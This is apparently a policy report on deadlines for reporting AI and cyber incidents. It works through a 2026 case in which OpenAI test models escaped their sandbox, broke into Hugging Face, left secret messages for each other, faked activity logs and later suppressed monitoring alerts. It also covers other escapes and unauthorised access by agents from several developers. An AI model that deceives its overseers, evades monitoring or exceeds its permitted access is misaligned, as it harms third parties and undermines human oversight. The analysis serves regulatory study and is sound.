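A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this record that a wrong statement is riskier than a late one. That would help explain why the filings contain so little information.

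### A ransomware gang's complaint

In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's attack. The complaint had no basis in Item 1.05, which didn't take effect until the following month. The gang presumably wanted to pressure a company that hadn't paid.

Banking groups claim that criminals have since used the rule this way more than once. The threat is strongest against a company that is hiding a material incident, and the rule exists to catch such companies. But a company that is still honestly investigating would also feel the pressure, and might announce too early or pay to keep the gang quiet.

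### The banks' petition and the case for the rule

On 22 May 2025, five banking and securities groups asked the SEC to withdraw Item 1.05. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) gives six reasons:

- public announcements undermine the confidential reports that companies make to government agencies
- the national security delay is too narrow and complicated, and it interferes with the response to an attack
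- companies can't tell which disclosures are mandatory
- criminals use the rule for extortion
- early announcements create problems with insurance and lawsuits
- companies become less willing to write frankly or share information about an attack

The first objection is the strongest. A company may have to announce an attack while the intruder is still in its network and an agency is quietly warning other targets. Leaving out technical details helps, but the attacker still learns from the announcement that the company has noticed. The complaint about confusion was fair in early 2024 but much weaker by the time of the petition, a year after Gerding's statement.

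The groups argue that the older rules on reporting material information would serve investors better. Those rules have no deadline for cyber incidents. Without Item 1.05, a company could often wait for its next quarterly report, and people would meanwhile buy its shares without knowing about the attack. That would be a real loss for an investor in a small company, where shares fell by an average of 7.49% after a filing. A fixed heading also lets investors find and compare incidents, which was part of the SEC's (2023) aim to "enhance and standardize" what companies disclose.

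The petition is right that the filings have often given investors little information, since only seven of the first 26 companies initially named a material impact. But that is a reason to improve the filings, and they did improve after the SEC intervened. Narrowing the rule, for example by allowing a longer delay for attacks still under way, would address the banks' best objection and keep the deadline.

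### The rule in late 2026

Item 1.05 was still in force in August 2026, and the SEC doesn't seem to have proposed changing it since. The SEC's current leadership is sceptical of disclosure rules in general. In January 2026 the chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the main body of disclosure requirements, and warned that an "avalanche" of information could bury what investors need (Debevoise, 2026). In November the SEC proposed cutting back its disclosure rules on executive pay (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, 2026).

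Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, not Regulation S-K, so the review doesn't directly threaten it. The annual cybersecurity disclosures that the SEC adopted alongside it are in Regulation S-K and look more exposed.

### Which frontier developers have to file

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded and must follow the rule. In January 2024, seven days after discovering an attack, Microsoft announced under Item 1.05 that hackers had taken employee data and internal documents. It filed an amendment in March.

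Item 1.05 doesn't apply to a private company until it becomes subject to SEC reporting, usually by selling shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in edgar.tools' list, which runs to mid-June 2026. Foreign companies listed in the United States follow a looser rule and file on a separate form, generally after they have made an incident public elsewhere.

The rule covers unauthorised events in a company's own systems, so it would apply to a theft of model weights but usually not to harm a model does to others. Suppose the developer in the earlier example of stolen weights is a listed company and notices the theft on Wednesday 3 March 2027. If it decides on Friday 5 March that the theft is material, it must tell the public by Thursday 11 March. Its confidential reports to New York and Illinois wouldn't be due until 13 May, because those states count a theft of weights as a critical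 safety incident only once it has led to death or injury, and the developer learns of the patient's death on 10 May.

A very large developer might never decide that an incident is material. The theft of a model's weights could ruin a company that sells little except access to that model, but Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and might judge the same theft immaterial to its investors, however dangerous the model was.

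## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident under each deadline

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It meant to keep them in an isolated test environment, but without being told to, they got out and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face suffered the breach, but OpenAI had trained the models that caused it, so the reporting rules differ on who should have reported and when.

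### When each company knew

Hugging Face announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dated the detection to "earlier this week", so probably no earlier than Monday 13 July. The company had already told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose models were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
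| 12 May | During training, an OpenAI agent leaves the first message for other agents in a shared software service |
| 26 May | An agent first reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages and the internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents attack outside systems, including Hugging Face's |
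| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 10 August | Cal OES tells legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside researchers publish theirs |
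| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Most of the dates for events inside the company come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates of the attack come from Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

Accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees began to see signs over the weekend after Hugging Face's announcement.

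These versions would change a reporting deadline by a few days at most. The late-May observations matter much more, because they came about eight weeks before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI says the people who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. It also concedes that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

### Whether it was a critical safety incident

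Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, gave the agency's view of SB 53 at a legislative hearing on 10 August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had examined the definition and found it arguable that no report was due, a less certain position than Cal OES's.

Three of the four parts don't apply because they require harm that didn't happen. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the parts on weight theft and loss of control, even though OpenAI did lose control of its models. The financial harm was also far too small to meet the catastrophic risk part, on its natural reading.

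That leaves the part on deception, which has three elements, all of which must hold.

This criterion requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could only call this possible, because the models might simply have tried every available way of solving the task, and nothing public showed whether they had hidden what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Those logs would have misled anyone at OpenAI who read them.

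The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena read this exclusion as covering only tests meant to bring out this particular behaviour. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, described the law as expressly excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. The narrower reading is better, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a contained setting, not to see whether a model would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

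The last element is that the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements, and a break-in with no injuries is far from mass casualties. However, the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Reasonable officials could disagree about this element, and the outcome probably depends on it.

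Cal OES announced its conclusion 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so it had much less evidence than is public now. It doesn't seem to have changed its mind. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is right in general, since otherwise OpenAI would have to report every successful phishing email to Cal OES. But it doesn't settle this case, because a developer's own models did the hacking.

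Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer has to judge deception and risk before it knows whether to report, although the report is supposed to help officials assess both. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois would ease this a little, but the developer would still have to judge how much the catastrophic risk had increased, and more facts may not settle that.

### The due dates

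The table shows deadlines counted from three dates, assuming that the incident was reportable under every rule. The first date is 26 May, the earliest day OpenAI's team could have noticed the internet access if OpenAI's timeline is complete. The other two are the dates of the public announcements. The New York and Illinois deadlines are calculated as if those laws had been in force.

| Rule | Who reports | From 26 May | From 16 July | From 21 July |
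|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | OpenAI | 10 June | 31 July | 5 August |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | OpenAI | 29 May | 19 July | 24 July |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI | 31 May | 21 July | 26 July |
| GDPR, 72 hours, if the agents took personal data | Hugging Face | No breach yet | 19 July | 24 July |
| CIRCIA as proposed, 72 hours | Hugging Face; OpenAI for harm to its own systems | 29 May (OpenAI only) | 19 July | 24 July |
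| SEC, four business days, if the companies were listed | Each for its own systems | 1 June (OpenAI only) | 22 July | 27 July |

The two companies would have counted from different days. Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July. By OpenAI's own account, that date is too early for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's announcement didn't identify the model. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its deadlines would have been 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California.

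#### The state AI laws

Officials would have learned almost nothing new from a report in late July, whichever state's deadline applied, because OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July already contained more than the date, reasons and short description that the state laws require. Arnold and Llerena suggest that events like this one could have a more relaxed deadline, so that a company can concentrate first on containing the damage.

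If the deadlines ran from the earlier date, a report on the May activity would have reached New York by 29 May, six weeks before the attack began, and California by 10 June, four weeks before. A warning could have been useful in those weeks, and a longer deadline would have used them up.

But the May activity is also the least likely to have qualified. OpenAI's team had noticed agents leaving notes for each other and reaching the internet without permission. It would be hard to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk when Cal OES didn't think an attack on another company met the threshold. Even a 24-hour deadline wouldn't have produced a report if the definition didn't cover the event.

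#### The EU Code

The Code fits the incident best because its cybersecurity class doesn't require anyone to be hurt, and OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office. The remaining doubt is whether the rules cover unreleased models.

According to OpenAI, an internal research model drove most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the same month, copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was already released when they did so, the exemption for unreleased models wouldn't cover that part of the incident.

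If OpenAI had sent its initial report on the last permitted day, 25 July, its first update would have been due by 22 August, four days before it published its full account. On 26 August some of OpenAI's research was still waiting for security upgrades, so the company could reasonably have argued that the incident wasn't over and that the 60-day period for a final report hadn't started.

#### The GDPR and breach notice laws

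Under the GDPR, the duty to report would fall on Hugging Face, and only if the agents reached personal data. By 16 July the company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI later wrote that the agents had obtained limited private data and login details for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Staff messages and user accounts usually contain personal data, so a notifiable breach is plausible.

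If Hugging Face became aware of such a breach on 13 July, its 72 hours would have ended on 16 July, the day it publicly disclosed the incident. Hugging Face would probably be only a processor for personal data in its customers' private datasets, so each of those customers would have its own 72 hours, starting when Hugging Face notified it.

Under American breach notice laws, the duty to notify would also fall on Hugging Face. If the agents had taken the kinds of personal information those laws cover, the company would have had to send letters to people in California and New York by 12 August, 30 days after 13 July.

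#### CIRCIA and the SEC rule

If CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA had been in force, Hugging Face would have had to report the incident, provided its revenue exceeded the federal limit for a small software company. If it had reasonably believed on 13 July that a covered incident had occurred, its report to CISA would have been due by 16 July.

OpenAI might have had to report even earlier, for harm to its own systems. It opened a security incident on 5 July after its agents took down an internal software service, and by 8 July it had revoked login details that the agents had obtained. If the disruption was serious enough, the report was due on 8 July, the day before the attack on outside systems began. OpenAI could argue that an outage in a research tool didn't disrupt its business. That would have been harder to argue about 19 July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of its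 research clusters. A report on that would have been due on 22 July.

The SEC rule applied to neither company because both were private. If Hugging Face had been listed and had judged the break-in material on the day the break-in became public, it would have had until 22 July to file. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to consider only the damage to its own systems, although investors might care more about what its models did to another company.

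### The victim's duty and the developer's duty

Breach and cyber laws require a report from the organisation whose systems failed, while the AI laws require one from the company that trained the model. Most of the rules in the table would therefore have required only one of the two companies to report, and neither had all the information. Hugging Face could describe the damage but not its source, and wrote that the attacker might be using a jailbroken commercial model or a freely downloadable one. An official with only that report would probably have looked for criminals. OpenAI could identify the source, but it learned of the attack up to a week after Hugging Face did.

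In the EU, Hugging Face would have reported to a data protection authority and OpenAI to the AI Office. CISA is the only agency in the table that might have received both reports and had a chance to match them. Hugging Face could also have told Cal OES, as any member of the public may, but it had no way of knowing that a frontier developer was involved.

Some victims depended entirely on OpenAI to tell them. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to notify the owners of the services directly. The deadline under any breach law that applied to these owners would normally have run from when they found out, which for most was probably when OpenAI's message arrived. The three state AI laws require a developer to tell officials, but not the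 organisations that its model has harmed.

It can also be hard to identify the victim. Forlini reported that the cloud company Modal Labs had said an OpenAI agent accessed its systems. Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. The agents had taken over an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers and used it as a base for the main attack. Under a breach law, that customer, which may have been the last to learn of the intrusion, would be the one to consider whether it had to report.

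OpenAI could have found out much sooner. It monitors the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched this monitoring on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. An alert that early would have helped Hugging Face more than any of the deadlines in the table.

### Incidents at OpenAI and other developers

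Other cases came to light before and after the Hugging Face attack, and most of them raise the same problem with the state definition. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In April, according to KQED, a researcher at Anthropic had challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, and then found a way to reach the wider internet.

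The Mythos case shows that the exclusion for evaluations can be hard to apply. If the model had deceived Anthropic while escaping, the exclusion would apply because the researcher had asked for the escape. It is much less clear that it would apply to what the model did next.

KQED wrote in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from other developers didn't mean they had none. That caution was justified, because by September both Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems. Reuters had also tied OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of the German-language website. Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either.

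A later disclosure comes closer to the definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't apply to agents in internal use, and suppressing an alert directly subverts a developer's monitoring. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the agents had acted deceptively and whether the risk had materially increased. If it decided that both were true, California's 15-day deadline applied. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state keeps the reports confidential.

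Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also pointed out that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed.

### What California's lawsuit alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation to find out more about the Hugging Face incident, rather than relying on the reporting duty. He announced it in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

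The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering people by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The central allegation about what OpenAI knew is that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Much of this is undisputed, since OpenAI has admitted that a team saw some of the signs in late May. The dispute is over whether the company ignored them or failed to pass them on. What the team knew could also affect a reporting deadline, because a court that followed European regulators' approach to Twitter and Booking.com would treat it as the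 company's knowledge, even if the people who ran the July response had never heard of it.

The independent investigation can't settle the point. METR worked on it with another research group, Redwood Research, and both agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI also limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which begins a month after the first signs. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" was still an open question.

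The complaint also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of many, and that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

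The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. The figure of 80 is probably the most reliable because the state attributes it to the company. But the complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control, so the count could include minor cases in which an agent reached a website it shouldn't have. Even so, California apparently got the number by investigating, not from reports under SB 53.

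OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report and OpenAI's stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. In July, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident.

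The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point that the problem is not unique to it, and OpenAI has published far more about this incident than the state laws would have required. But this doesn't resolve the allegation about May, which concerns what OpenAI's staff saw and whom they told.

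## Why reports come late, not at all or too often

Incident reports can be late, missing or unnecessary. These failures have different causes, and a shorter deadline would not address most of them.

### How much of a delay a deadline can remove

For two AI incidents that became public in autumn 2026, the known dates separate the delay in detecting the incident from the delay in reporting it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older tests after the Hugging Face attack, and told the agency on 10 September (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is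 Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

The table compares them with two earlier cases. The last column assumes a strict 72-hour limit, counted from the day the company learned of the incident.

| Incident | Detection lag | Filing lag | Delay a 72-hour limit would have removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence Health, missing schedules | Unknown | 101 to 106 days | 98 to 103 days |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | About 58 days | About 26 days | About 23 days |
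| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | About two months | A week or two | About a week |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 7 to 11 days | 1 day | None |

In all three AI incidents, most of the delay came before the company knew what its model had done. But four cases are weak evidence, and all four are ones that companies eventually admitted.

The 26 days OpenAI took are the part of the delay that a deadline could have shortened. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give the Australian agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Staged reporting would deal with this, because the company could send two sentences in August and the full account in September.

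Services Australia was also slow to respond. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Those 12 days are longer than most of the deadlines in the EU Code, and they don't count towards a deadline under any reporting law.

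### Clocks that a company can postpone

If the deadline runs from the company's own finding, as it does under the SEC rule and the DFS rule for financial firms, the company can delay its report without lying or missing the deadline, because the time before the finding doesn't count. It can leave a strange log entry with a junior engineer for a week, take its time hiring investigators, or ask them how the intruder got in before asking what the intruder took. A reasonable-belief test limits this practice, and so does the European regulators' habit of counting from the day a well-run company would have known.

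Frontier developers can also delay the start of the reporting period by not investigating. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer that never examines an agent's odd behaviour may never have enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what it finds in its assessments, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, the company benefits from assessing less.

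Even a developer that looks for incidents may not recognise its own agent. OpenAI took several days to connect its models with an attack that Hugging Face had already announced. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Unlike cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, these measures would shorten the time before the reporting deadline starts running.

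### Silence that the law allows

Most of the AI incidents that companies have kept quiet about so far probably didn't legally have to be reported. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no breakout, meaning an AI agent's escape from its test environment, has clearly met the state laws' definition. It also describes a case in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Higher fines wouldn't have made Google disclose the case sooner if it had no duty to report.

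Unsettled definitions also give companies discretion over what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what counted as an AI "incident" as of July 2025, and used a working definition that included near misses. The state laws mostly exclude near misses. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding. A company that prefers not to report can choose the narrowest defensible reading of the rules, and that reading will often be correct.

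The penalty does matter when a company knows it must report an incident but chooses not to, and a simple model shows how much.

### When reporting pays

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will report an incident when

q × F > C

where q is the chance that the authorities discover and punish its silence, F is the penalty, and C is the cost of reporting. Take a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and a one in ten chance of getting caught, so q is 0.1.

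| Law | Maximum penalty (F) | Expected penalty (q × F) |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York and Illinois AI laws, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| GDPR, 2% of turnover | $200 million | $20 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, 3% of turnover | $300 million | $30 million |

On these figures, the GDPR gives the company 200 times as much reason to report as SB 53 does.

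Whether that matters depends on C. The paperwork costs about $258, based on CISA's estimate that a cyber incident report takes three hours at about $86 an hour. A company would risk SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million to save that sum only if q were below about 0.03%. The larger cost is what a report may set off, such as a subpoena, lawsuits or a delayed product. If the company expects those to cost $5 million, reporting is still the less expensive choice under the GDPR. Under SB 53, silence is less expensive even if a fine is certain.

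### Actual fines

Regulators rarely impose anything near the maximum. Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for late notice and poor documentation. The ceiling for any company is at least €10 million, so Twitter paid at most 4.5% of what it could have owed. With the same q, a fine of that size gives an expected penalty of €45,000, about half the theoretical figure for SB 53. The GDPR's 200-fold advantage therefore disappears if companies look at actual fines instead of legal maximums, though California might also fine well below its maximum.

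American fines for late notice are similar in size. Presence Health paid $475,000, and as of May 2026 the SEC hadn't fined anyone for a late Item 1.05 filing. DFS's settlements were larger, but they also covered weak security, and some were with firms that had never reported.

Fines for the underlying failure complicate the model, because a report makes them more likely. Call that fine S, and let r be the chance of paying it after reporting. If the company stays silent, it pays S only if it gets caught, with probability q. It should then report when

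q × F > C + (r − q) × S

Capita's £14 million fine is a realistic example of the penalty for security failings. If reporting an incident raises the chance of such a fine from 10% to 30%, it adds £2.8 million to the company's expected costs, far more than the expected penalty for late notice. On this reasoning, a regulator that punishes bad security heavily and late notice lightly gives companies a financial incentive not to report.

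The national GDPR figures don't confirm that fines discourage reporting. Italy and Denmark fit the prediction, but the Netherlands has fined companies more than Italy has and still receives far more notifications per head. Habit and national guidance also matter, and many companies report simply because the law requires it.

The state AI laws don't fine a developer for having an incident, but developers still face an S. California's attorney general sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and Illinois's attorney general receives incident reports directly. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew, which would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. GovAI therefore proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and frankly. A safe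 harbour changes C, which under SB 53 probably does more than raising F, since the Legislature would have to raise F several times over to outweigh a serious lawsuit.

### Reputation

A company that authorities catch staying silent also loses trust, and if that loss is R, the expected cost of silence is q × (F + R). The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called OpenAI's breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained publicly that the company took nearly three months to disclose it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). If such exposure cost a developer a hypothetical $50 million in lost contracts, the expected loss from it would be $5 million, or 50 times the expected fine under SB 53.

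Research on data breaches gives reason to discount such numbers, because the harm to companies seldom seems to last. But those studies measure the effects of announcing a breach, not of being caught hiding one. Governments are also important customers for AI developers, and officials may remember a concealed incident longer than consumers would.

Concern about reputation can also discourage companies from reporting if the reports are public. The state AI laws have an advantage over the SEC rule in this respect because their reports are confidential. The state may still share a report, though, and a developer that expects a leak will treat it as public.

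### Needless reports

The same model explains over-reporting when the company is unsure whether the law covers an event. Let s be the chance that a regulator would decide the event was reportable. The company files when s × q × F is greater than C. Suppose filing costs $10,000 in lawyers' time and is unlikely to have worse consequences. With SB 53's maximum penalty, the company should file if s is above 10%. The threshold falls to 0.05% with the GDPR's maximum, so the company should report almost anything.

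Low thresholds, large penalties and vague tests all lead companies to report too often, but not equally. The GDPR's low threshold makes many unimportant reports compulsory, so companies would file them even if they all understood the law. Vagueness seems to have caused the needless filings under the SEC rule, because companies made them although the SEC had fined nobody, and made fewer once its staff had explained the test.

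The same law can lead to both too many reports and too few, because reporting harms a company more for some incidents than for others. Companies report a misdirected email because doing so does them little harm, but some hide a theft that would humiliate them and bring lawsuits. Regulators who count only the reports they receive could therefore see many minor incidents and miss the worst ones.

### What is different about AI developers

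Outsiders often expose companies that hide a data breach, for example when stolen records appear for sale or a bank traces fraudulent payments back to one shop. Outsiders have also revealed AI breakouts. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as from AI firms. So when an agent attacks somebody else's computers, the chance that a hidden incident will be discovered isn't necessarily small.

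The state definition, though, covers a different set of events. The only part that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its own developer. Such deception may have no outside victim, in which case only employees would know about it and whistleblowers would be the main check. For the other parts, somebody will notice the death or injury but may not be able to tell that a model contributed to it. A hospital hit by a cyberattack, for example, knows it was attacked but not which company's stolen model wrote the code.

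Regulators also don't know how many reports to expect. According to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), developers identified similar, previously undisclosed incidents at other firms only after OpenAI's disclosure. California's government refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and OpenAI alone reportedly counted more than 80 losses of control in testing. None of this gives a base rate for critical safety incidents, because few or none of the events met the definition.

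With so few filers, failures to report would be hard to detect statistically. If developers had to send California an average of two reports a year, and incidents happened independently, there would be about a 14% chance of a year with no reports even if every developer obeyed the law. European data protection authorities receive 443 notifications a day, so they would notice within days if half the notifying companies stopped.

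One benefit of having so few frontier developers is that an official can know them all by name and call them when something looks wrong. A developer that hides an incident will also face the same few officials for years afterwards, unlike a dentist who skips one breach notice.

### Whether officials could receive too many AI reports

With the present filers, the volume of reports is not a serious objection to a lower reporting threshold. If 15 companies each filed a report every week, officials would receive 780 a year, or about two a day, whereas CISA expects about 70 a day under CIRCIA. If OpenAI had reported all of its roughly 80 losses of control, the total would have been less than a fifth of what European authorities receive in a day under the GDPR.

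There could be too many reports if near misses counted and developers defined them loosely. Companies run agents constantly, and software could generate a report whenever an agent tried to access something it shouldn't. Extending the duty to more companies would be riskier still. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to reach beyond frontier models, because developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and University of Toronto researchers had shown that freely available models could power a computer worm. Their concern is reasonable, but a mandatory duty on that scale would recreate the conditions that overwhelmed the data protection authorities, with many inexperienced filers reporting mostly minor events.

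An AI incident report may also take much longer to assess than a report of a misdirected email. Two a day would be a heavy load for an office with a handful of specialists if they had to work out each time whether a model had meant to deceive somebody.

### What the proposals would change

Several people and institutions proposed changes to AI incident reporting in the second half of 2026. Most of the proposals focus on which events developers should report, with little on when they should report them.

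| Proposal | What developers would report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena, July | Model theft and loss of control even without harm, and other events that reveal new risks | Fast for the most severe events, slower for many others, with a short first notice where needed |
| OpenAI, August | Certain serious incidents during training and evaluation | No change reported |
| GovAI, September | Near misses, and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | No number of days in its seven recommendations |
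| White House task force and federal agencies, October | Incidents and, voluntarily, near misses | "Immediately", with the process still in design |
| California, November | An expanded set of safety incidents | None in the published list of proposals |

#### Arnold and Llerena

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report any loss of control or deception. Developers would also report whatever else is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber abilities, and failures of safety or security. Agencies would have the power to refine the list by regulation and to investigate, because officials often won't know which details they need until after an event.

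This would cover nearly everything that went unreported in 2026, but "unexpected" is at least as vague as "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer would have to guess what would surprise an official, and vague tests elsewhere have led to both missing reports and needless ones. Regulations could include examples, but Cal OES has no rulemaking power, so California would first have to grant it.

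They would reserve fast reports for a small subset of severe incidents and allow more time for many others. Where fast reporting would interfere with containing the damage, a company could send a simple notice, then a thorough report after the event or when officials ask. They also favour periodic reports on unreleased models.

The Australian case suggests that the short notice should be the general rule. By mid-August OpenAI was reconstructing events from June, so it had little to contain, and a slower timetable would have given it a lawful reason to do what it later apologised for. Arnold and Llerena want reports to show how quickly a developer alerted the organisations its model affected, but they don't propose a deadline for alerting them. That deadline would matter more to Services Australia or the Philadelphia police than any report to a state office.

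#### OpenAI's request

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

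The definition is clearer than the existing one, and the word "could" means it covers some near misses. It would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Australian portal, where the agent found a way to make the server run its instructions. It wouldn't cover the false police tip, because the model didn't bypass anyone's security. It also wouldn't cover 20 incomplete visa applications that Hoefer says another Anthropic model filed on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. A model that deceived only its developer wouldn't be covered either, though SB 53's existing definition might apply.

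The monitoring requirement is the more valuable half of the request because it helps companies detect incidents sooner. OpenAI had not switched on its own monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The request reached legislators only days before their session ended, and in November the state was still recommending an expansion.

#### Near misses and the federal guidance

In October three federal bodies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. Incidents caused primarily by an attacker's instructions don't count.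 A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

That definition depends on whether an agent broke the limits of its task, which an engineer can usually tell without judging whether the model meant to deceive anyone or forecasting catastrophic risk. People could still disagree about what counts as "significant", but the test is much easier to apply than the state one, and it would cover the visa applications. Legislators who want to widen the state laws could adopt the definition if they accept that it was designed for voluntary use.

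#### California's recommendations and triage

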